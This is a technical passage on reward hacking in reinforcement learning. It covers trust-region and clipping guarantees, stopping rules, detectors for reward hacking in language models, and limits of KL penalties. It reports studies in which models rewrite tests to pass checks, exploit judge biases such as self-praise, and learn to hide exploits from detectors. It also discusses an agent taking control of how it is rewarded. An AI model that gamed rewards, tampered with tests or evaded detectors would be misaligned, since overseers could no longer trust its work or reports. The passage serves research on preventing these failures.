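The advantage of an action is the return from taking it and then following the current policy, minus the return from following the current policy throughout. Let A be the average advantage of the actions π′ chooses, over the states that the current policy visits. If A is positive and the largest possible reward is R, then setting α = (1 − γ)A/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least A²/(8R). This holds even if the greedy policy chooses worse actions than the current policy in some states, as long as A is positive.

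The guaranteed gain is usually tiny. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and A = 0.005, the rule gives the greedy policy a weight of 1/80,000 in the updated policy and guarantees a gain of about 0.000003.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee from mixtures to any new policy. Their algorithm, TRPO, maximizes an estimate of the new policy's return:

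L(π_new) = J(π_old) + Σ w_old(s) · Σ π_new(a|s) · A(s, a).

Here w_old(s) is how often the old policy visits state s, with discounting, and A(s, a) is the advantage under the old policy. The formula would be exact with the new policy's visits, but the algorithm has no data on those yet. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and M the size of the largest advantage. Then

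J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 4γMδ² / (1 − γ)².

One of the paper's two proofs runs the policies side by side with shared randomness, so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − δ. The estimate L correctly accounts for the first time they choose different actions and is wrong only if they do so again, so its error grows with δ² rather than δ.

When the two policies are identical, the right-hand side equals J(π_old), so its maximum over new policies is at least J(π_old). If an algorithm picks the policy that reaches this maximum, that policy's actual return is at least as high as the maximum. Repeating this step gives a sequence of policies whose return never falls.

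In practice, TRPO departs from the theorem. Replacing δ² with the KL divergence turns the deduction into a KL penalty, but when γ = 0.99 its coefficient is about 39,600 times M, which makes the updates extremely small. Schulman, Levine and colleagues therefore used a hard limit of 0.01 nats per update, averaged over states, and ignored errors in the estimated advantages. At that limit, the theorem allows a loss of 396M, but no policy can lose more than 100M when γ = 0.99, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the updates TRPO makes. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a worst-case bound for limits on the average divergence, and that bound also depends on the size of the limit.

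TRPO still trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, while a version with a fixed penalty coefficient instead of the limit could not train them to hop or walk forward. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same kind of bound for training language models, with the policy that generated the samples as the old policy.

### Clipping in PPO

PPO replaces the hard limit with a change to the objective. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), each sampled action contributes

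min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where ρ is the action's probability ratio between the new policy and the old one, A is its estimated advantage, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose an action has an advantage of 1. Raising its ratio from 1 to 1.2 raises the objective from 1 to 1.2, but raising the ratio further adds nothing. If the ratio instead falls to 0.5, the objective falls to 0.5, so training still has a reason to correct the mistake.

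However, clipping doesn't stop a ratio from leaving the range. All actions share the network's weights, so an update that makes one action more likely can push another action's ratio past 1.2, and the clipped term doesn't pull it back.

On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, 0.74 with the best KL penalty on each update, and −0.39 with no limit. The negative average came from one task, on which PPO with no limit did much worse than random. These results support limiting updates, but they don't show whether doing so reduces proxy exploitation, because the reward used in training was also the measure of success.

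### A guarantee about the proxy

Every quantity in these theorems comes from the reward function that training uses. If that function is a proxy, the theorems guarantee that the proxy return won't fall, but the true return could still fall.

In the three-answer example, the policy's answers don't affect which prompts it receives, so L is exact and the theorem subtracts nothing from it. Any update that shifts probability from the plain answer to the exploit is therefore guaranteed to improve the proxy return. A run made up entirely of guaranteed improvements can end with the policy always giving the exploit, at a true return of −10.

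A limit on each update bounds how much the true return can fall in that update, but the next update can lower it again. In the example, where rewards span a range of 11, the range bound for KL divergence implies that an update of 0.001 nats can lower the true return by at most 0.25.

TRPO's limit also gives little protection against new behavior. It caps KL(π_old ‖ π_new), which averages over the old policy's answers, so answers that the old policy didn't give barely affect it. Under a limit of 0.01 nats, an answer that the old policy never gave can rise to 1 percent of all answers in one update. A cap on KL(π_new ‖ π_old) would rule that answer out.

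### How small updates add up

When two policies are close together, the KL divergence between them grows with the square of their distance. For example, suppose a policy picks a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If training moves the mean by m, the KL divergence is exactly m²/2, so an update of 0.001 nats moves the mean by about 0.045.

After 100 such updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by about 4.5, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is 10 nats, 10,000 times the divergence of one update. If the policy instead picks many numbers and each update moves their means in a direction unrelated to the other updates, the squared distances add up, and the divergence after 100 updates is only about 0.1 nats. Both runs satisfy the same limit on each update. To guarantee a total of at most 10 nats over 1,000 updates, a designer would have to limit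 each one to 0.00001 nats.

Language-model training looks more like the first case, because the divergence in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The three-answer example shows how quickly this can do harm. Suppose each update picks the policy with the highest proxy return within 0.001 nats of the latest one. The true return peaks after about 5 updates and drops below the reference policy's after about 8. After about 70 updates, the policy gives the exploit 99 percent of the time and has diverged from the reference by 6.8 nats. If the reference gave the exploit only once in a trillion times, an optimizer with access to every answer's score would still reach that 99 percent rate in about 100 updates.

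Real training may take much longer, because the policy has to produce the exploit before training can reinforce it. Small updates also help indirectly by producing intermediate policies that a designer can test. In the example, stopping after the fifth update would be close to ideal, but the designer would have to know when to stop.

### Why the true return turns down

Karwowski and colleagues use the geometry of visit counts to work out when to stop. The visit counts of all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. The corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. A policy lies on a face when it never takes some action. The true and proxy returns are both linear on this shape, so maximizing the proxy return leads to a corner. For one prompt with three answers, the polytope is a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always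 gives the same answer.

Steepest ascent from inside the polytope starts in a straight line, and the true return rises along that line if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it can't continue in that direction, so it turns and follows the face. The new direction may lower the true return.

The original exploit can't show this, because the true return falls from the start. If the exploit is instead only a padded answer with a true reward of 0.4, the angle is about 86 degrees.

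| Point on the path | Plain | Good | Exploit | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.504 | 0.499 |
| Path meets the boundary | 0% | 24.9% | 75.1% | 4.004 | 0.549 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5 | 0.4 |

At first, two thirds of the probability that the exploit gains comes from the plain answer and one third from the good answer, so the true return rises. Once the plain answer has no probability left, any further gain comes from the good answer, and the true return falls.

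Under steepest ascent, the proxy return rises more slowly after each turn. In the example, it rises by 3.74 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 2.83 on the second. If a later stretch were steeper than an earlier one, going straight to the end of the later stretch would have been steeper than the direction the path took, and this route was available because the polytope is convex. A slower rise in the proxy return therefore indicates that the path has turned away from the proxy's direction, and after each turn the true return may start to fall.

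### A rule for stopping

Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, where θ is no more than 90 degrees. Write J̃ for the proxy return, F for the visit counts and ũ for the part of the proxy's reward vector that lies along the allowed directions. By Corollary 1 in the paper by Karwowski and colleagues, the designer should stop before the first stretch on which

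( J̃(next) − J̃(current) ) / |F_next − F_current| < sin θ · |ũ|.

The left-hand side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance. In the example, |ũ| is 3.74 and the sine of 86 degrees is almost 1, so the threshold is 3.73. The first stretch just passes, the second fails, and training stops at the boundary, where the true return is highest. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round and would stop at the start.)

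The proof adds two angles. Let φ be the angle between a stretch of the path and the proxy's direction, so that the proxy return rises by |ũ| · cos φ per unit of distance. The true reward may point in any direction within θ of the proxy's. In the worst case it tilts directly away from the path and makes an angle of φ + θ with it. The true return then falls if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which happens exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. Multiplying both sides by |ũ| gives the rule.

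Before the rule stops training, the true return cannot have fallen for any true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. Since the path's slope only decreases, every later stretch would also fail the test, so the stopping point has the highest worst-case true return of any point on the path. If another algorithm's slope doesn't decrease steadily, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still stops before the true return can fall.

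This rule protects the designer by checking that the proxy return is still rising efficiently. It ignores how far the policy has moved, so it does not keep the policy close to where it started. Inside the polytope, the slope always equals |ũ|, so the rule never stops a run before the policy reaches a face. In the example, it stops at a policy that gives the exploit in three answers out of four, about 4.8 nats from the reference.

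### What the rule costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the small simulated environments described earlier, which also included grids with a cliff edge and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. True return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 data points without the rule, and in none with it.

But stopping early gives up improvement when the true return would have kept rising. The table shows, for one of the two training methods, how much true reward the stopping rule lost compared with optimizing the proxy fully. The other method gave similar results.

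| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Random | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |

The rule typically lost almost no reward in the random environments but nearly half of it in the cliff environment. Every kind of environment had runs in which the rule lost all or nearly all of the reward. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall in true return is essential.

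Stopping early can give up true return because the rule guards against every true reward within the angle. Suppose the exploit in the example were the best answer, with a true reward of 2, and the designer knew only that the angle was at most 60 degrees. The threshold would be 3.24, so training would stop at the boundary with a true return of 1.75, even though continuing would have raised it to 2.

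### When the angle is wrong

In these experiments, the researchers knew the true reward and could calculate the angle. A designer has to estimate the angle, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low. In the padded-answer example, a designer who believed the angle was at most 45 degrees would use a threshold of 2.65. The second stretch has a slope of 2.83, so training would continue to the end, where the true return is 0.4. Karwowski and colleagues warn that the result can be as bad as with no rule. An estimate that is too high is safe but gives up more reward.

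The paper states the theorem for angles up to 180 degrees, but the formula works only up to 90, because the sine decreases beyond that. For the original exploit, whose angle is 164 degrees, the formula would give a threshold of about 1.03. Both stretches would pass, so training would continue to a true return of −10, although at that angle it should not start at all.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from a limited number of expensive expert judgments. This would be very hard for a language model. The angle ignores how often a policy gives each answer, and nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so the angle depends mostly on how the two rewards score gibberish. A reward model could be excellent on sensible text and still be at nearly 90 degrees to the true reward. The covariance rule avoids this problem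 because it weights answers by their current probability, but it has no comparable guarantee about what happens later in training.

In another version of the algorithm, the designer improves the proxy whenever the rule would stop training, which reduces the angle and lets training continue. If the designer can make the angle as small as necessary, this process ends at the best policy for the true reward.

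For language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested a similar process in simulation, training a new reward model in each round and using a gold reward model as the standard. Overoptimization decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimization never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, although it left less room for optimization.

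### Stopping signals for language models

Designers of language models can't calculate these angles, so they look for signs that training has started to do harm. The simplest way to stop early is to choose the number of steps in advance, but the right number varies enormously.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a known exploit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on scores from a language-model judge, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They tried four kinds of bonus on each of two datasets. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478. Stopping at step 100 would have been too late in two of these runs and more than 300 steps too early in two others.

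Exploitation tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. A likely reason is that training on the legitimate part of the score also reinforces the feature. The designer may therefore have the least time to react when an exploit looks like good work.

A better signal comes from a second judge that is not used in training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger model from a different family scores the policy's answers every 20 steps, alongside the training judge. A falling held-out score is a warning sign if the training score is rising. A constant bias in either judge can't cause this pattern, because it shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount. But biases are not always constant. If the policy adopts a style that the held-out judge marks down for no good reason, the held-out score will fall even though the answers are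 no worse.

*EvalStop* (2026) turns this kind of signal into a rule that automatically stops a run based on separate evaluation scores. In a simulated mix of healthy and hacking runs, 98 percent of the runs it stopped were hacking, and it stopped only 1.5 percent of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped every run at a fixed point had far more false alarms, and one that waited for the training loss to level off caught about half as many hacking runs. The researchers had not yet tested the rule on real training runs, where evaluation scores may be noisier or may miss the exploit.

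*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) provides some evidence from real training. It used a statistical detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to one trained with the same reward model and no stopping rule, and to one trained with a KL penalty. This fits the finding that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping. A penalty strong enough to prevent hacking may also hold back useful changes, while a good detector can let training continue until hacking starts.

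Disagreement among several reward models is easier to measure, since it requires no stronger judge. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains several models on different parts of the data and uses the standard deviation of their scores to flag unfamiliar answers. However, the models may all make the same mistake. If the human comparisons favored long answers, every model will probably give the exploit in the three-answer example a high score, and the disagreement will be close to zero.

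The evidence on disagreement is mixed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites experiments in which cautiously combining reward models substantially reduced overoptimization, especially when the training labels were noisy. But it reports a negative result for selecting by disagreement, and it cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples to label by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

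### Predicting when exploitation will take over

In programming tasks, a designer can sometimes detect exploits directly, for example when the model tampers with the tests that check its code. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs with two known loopholes and recorded the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were exploits. The exploitation rate before training predicted this step poorly. Some models that exploited the loopholes more often at the start took longer to reach the 50% threshold, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different steps.

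The simulator tracks, for each programming problem, the probabilities that the model will solve it correctly, exploit the loophole or do something else. It learns from past runs how each batch of attempts changes these probabilities, including on other problems, and simulates new runs. After learning from ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, it predicted the median takeover step for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model.

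Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. With the same problems, the chosen orders let the model train 96.6 percent longer before exploitation took over. Moving from easy to hard problems made exploitation worse. Unlike stopping early, choosing a good order leaves more time for useful learning, but the simulator needs examples of the exploit to learn from. Its threshold is also very late for a safety limit, because half of all attempts are exploits by then.

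### The stopping signal is also a proxy

A held-out judge, a benchmark or an exploit detector can be wrong in the same ways as a training reward. In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues treat every evaluator as a compressed version of what people want, and warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots. The Llama policy that praised its own refusals fooled its training judge, the gold standard and a public benchmark, so a stopping rule based on any of these would have let training continue.

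The experiments with known exploits contain a similar case. When Wang, Hao and colleagues rewarded self-praise while training the model to follow instructions, it scored 23.7 on a test of that skill, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the other 8.5. A designer who relied on Arena-Hard would have chosen the model that was worse at following instructions. The researchers suggest that such exploits may happen to appeal to the benchmark's judge.

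Even a perfect judge may detect a fall in true return too late if the harm is rare. In the three-answer example, the true return of the exact KL-penalized policy peaks at 0.536 and then falls back to the reference policy's level of 0.489. A designer would need to score about 5,000 answers at each of these two points for the difference to be twice its standard error. With 100 answers per check, the fall from the peak would not reach that threshold until the exploit made up about 7 percent of answers, when the true return would already be negative.

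A flawed signal does less damage if it is used only to decide when to stop training. A training reward influences every update, so the policy can learn to exploit its errors in detail. A held-out judge that scores 25 checkpoints can only influence which of the 25 the designer keeps. The judge's errors matter mainly if they coincide with the training reward's, so a somewhat weaker judge with different faults may be more useful than a stronger one built from the same model or data as the reward.

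This advantage shrinks as the designer uses the signal more. Adding an exploit detector to the reward can train the model to hide its exploits, which is one reason Deng and colleagues try to predict exploitation instead of penalizing it. Restarting training with new settings until the detector flags nothing can have the same effect more slowly, because it favors runs whose exploits the detector misses.

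## How much depends on the reference policy

A designer who distrusts both the proxy and the judge that decides when to stop may prefer to rely on the reference policy, since staying near it requires no scores. But every guarantee that comes from closeness has the form

J(π) ≥ J(π₀) − (largest possible loss),

so it is worth only as much as the reference's own true return, J(π₀). Suppose the reference in the three-answer example gave the plain answer 50 percent of the time, the good answer 40 percent and the exploit 10 percent. Its true return would be −0.6. A limit that allowed a loss of at most 0.1 would then guarantee only −0.7, which is worse than always giving the plain answer.

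A worse reference policy also makes optimization more dangerous. If the plain answer's probability stays at 50 percent and the exploit takes its probability from the good answer, the covariance between proxy and true reward turns negative once the exploit's probability exceeds about 0.53 percent. Above that, even the smallest amount of KL-penalized optimization lowers the true return.

### An imitation of a trusted agent

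The people who wrote a language model's demonstrations may never behave in a certain harmful way, but the reference policy only imitates them. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether a policy that stays close to the imitation also stays close to how those people behave.

Learning to predict what people do makes KL(people ‖ imitation) small. Like the divergence that TRPO limits, this one rises very little when the imitation gives a small probability to something people never do. If people never give the exploit and the imitation gives it once in a thousand times, that adds only 0.001 nats. For a policy identical to this imitation, KL(policy ‖ imitation) is zero but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two small divergences need not add up to a small one. As before, a policy within 0.1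 nats of such an imitation can give the exploit 3.7 percent of the time.

Cohen and colleagues argue that in new situations, more data does not drive the exploit's probability to zero, even for an ideal learner. They study a Bayesian imitator, which considers many hypotheses about how the demonstrators choose actions, weights each by its prior plausibility and past accuracy, and predicts with the weighted average. Their version, Solomonoff induction, includes every computable hypothesis and gives a hypothesis that takes n bits to program a prior weight of about 2⁻ⁿ.

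For example, suppose all the demonstrations date from before 2030. One hypothesis is that the demonstrators will carry on as before, and another is that they will do so until 2030 and then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. Both predict every recorded action equally well, so data from before 2030 can't change their relative weights. The second has less weight only because its program is longer, since it must include the date and a procedure for maximizing the reward. If that takes 40 extra bits, its weight is 2⁻⁴⁰ times that of the first.

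If an agent acts on the second hypothesis, this low weight adds at most a fixed amount to its total KL divergence, however many actions it takes. When a mixture gives a policy a share f, the policy's total KL divergence from the mixture is at most log(1/f). With f = 2⁻⁴⁰, that is about 28 nats, or less than 0.00003 nats per action over a million actions.

Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes this. Let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, U the utility function the agent maximizes, and E an event that has never happened before. Once E happens, then for any value v below the best achievable utility, some policy exceeds v with a total KL divergence from the imitator below a limit proportional to

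K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d.

Here ξ is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far, and the program needs the product v·ξ to search for a suitable policy. The constant d covers the code for the search. The formula does not include how safely the demonstrators behaved, the amount of training data, or the length of the agent's life.

More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as log(log t), where t is time. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

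The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal utility is harmful. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be, because an agent in the real world might get the most reward by taking control of how people reward it. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it, and no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. The argument carries over to real models only if they too assign more than negligible probability to simple behavior absent from their training data.

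Limiting total variation distance instead of penalizing KL divergence would be worse, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest value to the optimizer gain probability. In the three-answer example, a KL penalty also raises the probability of the good answer, but a total variation limit of 0.01 would move 1 percent of probability from the plain answer to the exploit and lower the true return from 0.489 to 0.389.

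### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way by fine-tuning an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played the student and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier rated how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

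They first tried an ordinary KL penalty but could not find a weight that worked. The penalty either became negligible once the agent found a rewarding strategy, or was so strong that the agent never learned. They therefore built a policy network that cannot exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole episode, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and silence lets many more replies fit into 256 tokens. The agents used most of their budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. Agents with 10 nats did the same with only moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat agents' in 84.7 percent of comparisons and to the 20-nat agents'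 in 88.7 percent.

If a policy always does something that the reference does once in 22,000 times, its divergence from the reference is 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher in even one of 22,000 real conversations would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agents diverged more from human behavior than from Mixtral. This is a guess, because no one can measure the agents' divergence from the people who wrote the training text.

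The researchers also lengthened the episodes without changing the total divergence budget, which lowers the average divergence per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token therefore offers little reassurance in a long conversation, and the researchers advise developers to track the total divergence.

The evidence comes from only seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had not learned enough. The resulting behavior, a teacher that stays silent, is also not catastrophic. The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator into a simple pattern without moving it far from the reference policy, but it doesn't test whether the policies that maximize reward in more serious settings are simple enough for the theorem to matter.

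### An imitator that can decline to act

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian average with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator gives it.

| | Weight | Plain | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hypothesis B | 0.3 | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| Hypothesis C | 0.1 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
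| Bayesian average | | 48% | 51.5% | 0.5% |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 40% | 38% | 0% |

The pessimistic probabilities add up to only 78 percent. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), where Cohen, Hutter and Nanda introduced this imitator, the remaining 22 percent is the probability that it asks the demonstrator to choose.

If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so any limit on its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrator. If that limit is finite, the policy can't take any action that the demonstrator never takes.

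A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more likely hypotheses. For the correct hypothesis to remain plausible forever with probability 1 − δ, α must be below δ times its prior weight. If the correct hypothesis takes 100 bits to program and δ is 1 percent, α must be below about 10⁻³². Such a small α can leave a vast number of hypotheses plausible, and the more they disagree, the more often the imitator asks for help.

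An agent with a KL limit to this imitator may have no available action that satisfies the limit, so it must be free to decline to act, and someone must be on hand to take over when it does. The 2021 paper proves that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over all time, is finite. The probability of asking therefore falls towards zero, but the number of questions may keep growing. For example, if the probability at step t were t to the power −0.4, the imitator would ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps.

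No one knows how to build a practical version either. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might omit the hypothesis that matters. They also expect the method to limit very capable systems, since it excludes behavior that no demonstrator would show.

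Imitation looks safer under stronger assumptions. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves performance guarantees for a cloned policy when the demonstrations are independent episodes from one fixed expert. Such episodes repeat the same task, whereas the agent in Cohen and colleagues' theorem acts in one long run in which new situations keep arising. The guarantees also assume a minimum probability for actions, which keeps the KL divergence finite but leaves some probability on actions the expert would never take.

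Caution can also come from the agent's own beliefs. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies a Bayesian agent that believes a very large negative reward is possible, although its actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, the agent believes a novel scheme could lower its reward far more than raise it, so it becomes wary of such schemes.

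### Demonstrations that already cheat

The demonstrations may contain exploits. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model edits two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is right. A model can therefore earn the proxy reward by rewriting the test or changing the target.

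The researchers collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept those that passed the test. This filter relies on the proxy, so it also kept solutions in which o4-mini had cheated, which made up about 1.2 percent of the remaining 15,599. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on these solutions, then trained the models further by reinforcement learning on the proxy reward.

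Only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B were not among them, but after the fine-tuning they went from almost no cheating at the start of reinforcement learning to a peak of 80 to 90 percent. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent. One of these, Llama-3.2-3B, reached about 80 percent when the researchers used a smaller dataset and raised the share of cheating demonstrations to 5 percent or more.

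The demonstrations also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, nearly always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

The published training settings list no KL coefficient, so these experiments do not show whether a penalty would have helped. But contamination would weaken a penalty by reducing the KL divergence between a cheating policy and the reference. Suppose the demonstrations raised the reference model's rate of cheating from one in a million to one in a hundred. The divergence of a policy that cheats 96 percent of the time would then fall from 13.1 nats to 4.3. The designer might not notice the change in the reference model, since it would rarely cheat at either rate.

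When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any remedy they tried. Telling the model not to tamper with the test also reduced cheating, but the stricter version of that instruction brought the true reward down to zero. Filtering worked well because the researchers could check every solution's arithmetic exactly. It would be less reliable for essays or advice, where a reviewer may miss the cheating.

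### When the reference has the wrong mix of answers

With a pass-or-fail reward, the ideal KL-penalized policy keeps the reference's mix of correct answers and wrong answers that pass. This may protect the designer if ordinary training would make the mix worse, but *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) reports a case where it does the opposite.

They trained a tiny transformer with 101,706 parameters to multiply two numbers from 2 to 9. There are 64 such problems and 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. They taught the base model to give these wrong answers occasionally. It was right 44.1 percent of the time, and of the probability it gave to accepted answers, an average of 12.8 percent was on the wrong one.

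They then varied how many problems shared the same accepted error. When the checker accepted each error on only one problem, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty reduced the wrong share from 12.8 to 2.5 percent and raised accuracy to 97.4 percent. The problems share the network's weights, so each time the checker rejected an answer on one problem, training made that answer less likely on the others. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, no rejections on other problems made it less likely, and the average wrong share ended at 16 percent, with large differences between runs. To confirm the explanation, they gave each problem its own copy of the network, and the number of problems sharing the error no longer affected the result.

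When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, raising the KL coefficient β to 0.3 brought the share of accepted answers that were wrong back to its original level, but accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. Restoring the base model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers accounts for roughly two thirds of this loss, since a policy that gave only accepted answers in that mix would be right about 87 percent of the time. The rest arises because the penalty also leaves some probability on answers that the checker rejects.

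At the other extreme, when all problems accepted the same error and the researchers tripled the learning rate, the wrong share rose by 60 percentage points, so a penalty pulling the policy towards the base model's mix would have helped. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the base model's mix is better than the one training would reach. Their model is very small, they planted the errors, and even the direction of the change could depend on the learning rate. The result is a counterexample to the idea that a KL penalty is always the cautious choice, but it doesn't show how often this happens in large models.

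### Rare exploits and rare excellent answers

Even a reference that behaves well most of the time gives the designer a problem, because the best possible answers may be as rare as the worst. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, prove a bound that applies equally to both. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, most answers earn nothing, and the reference gives a rewarded answer with total probability p. The ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight β then satisfies

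TV ≤ (exp(R/β) − 1) · p.

The proof uses the formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and divides by a constant that is at least 1. Unrewarded answers therefore can't gain probability, and the rewarded ones together have at most exp(R/β) · p. Their total gain, which equals the total variation distance, is at most exp(R/β) · p − p.

With R = 1, β = 0.2 and p equal to one in a million, the policy moves at most 0.00015 from the reference policy in total variation distance. If the rewarded answers are exploits, the KL penalty gives excellent protection against them. Zeng and colleagues instead consider rewarded answers that are rare successes in a long chain of reasoning, where the same bound explains why training fails to improve the model. They add rewards for promising intermediate steps, which supply information about the task that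 the KL penalty lacks.

Weakening the penalty makes the policy more likely to give high-reward answers that are rare under the reference policy, whether those answers are excellent or are exploits. At β = 0.05, an answer with the maximum reward and a reference probability of one in a million would make up 99.8 percent of the ideal policy's answers.

No choice of distance resolves this, as adding a brilliant answer to the three-answer example shows. The reference gives the brilliant answer and the exploit once in a thousand times each, and the proxy scores both at 5, but the true reward is 10 for the brilliant answer and −10 for the exploit. KL divergence, chi-squared divergence, total variation distance and the largest probability ratio all stay the same if we swap the two answers' probabilities, so a limit that holds the exploit to 1 percent of answers also holds the brilliant answer to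 1 percent. Quantilizers treat the two alike as well. To favor the brilliant answer over the exploit, the designer has to correct the proxy or change the reference.

According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, penalties in general involve a trade-off when the reference policy performs poorly. A strong penalty keeps the trained policy poor too, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy. The paper also says that no penalty weight is likely to lead to near-optimal behavior when neither the reference nor the proxy is good enough.

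Its experiments use the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments and a harder version of the tomato world, in which the reference policy had learned to water only some of the tomatoes. The researchers used the true reward to choose the penalized method's divergence and weight, which gave that method an advantage. Their own method still performed better. It corrects the proxy using comparisons between runs of the reference policy and runs of the policy that maximizes the current proxy. It worked about as well when a randomly initialized policy replaced the reference, because the reference only had to provide a contrast. However, it needed hundreds or thousands of comparisons per round, which the researchers simulated from the true reward.

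### Better references and moving references

Defenders of closeness can reply that a better reference relaxes the trade-off, and the three-answer example supports them. If filtering reduced the exploit from one answer in a thousand to one in a million, the highest true return on the KL-penalized path would rise from 0.536 to about 0.83. That peak would come at a divergence of 0.31 nats instead of 0.021, so the designer could allow far more optimization. If filtering removed the exploit completely, the true return could approach 1. Countdown-Code provides experimental support, since filtering the demonstrations gave both the least cheating and the highest true reward. However, that experiment improved the starting policy and did not test a penalty.

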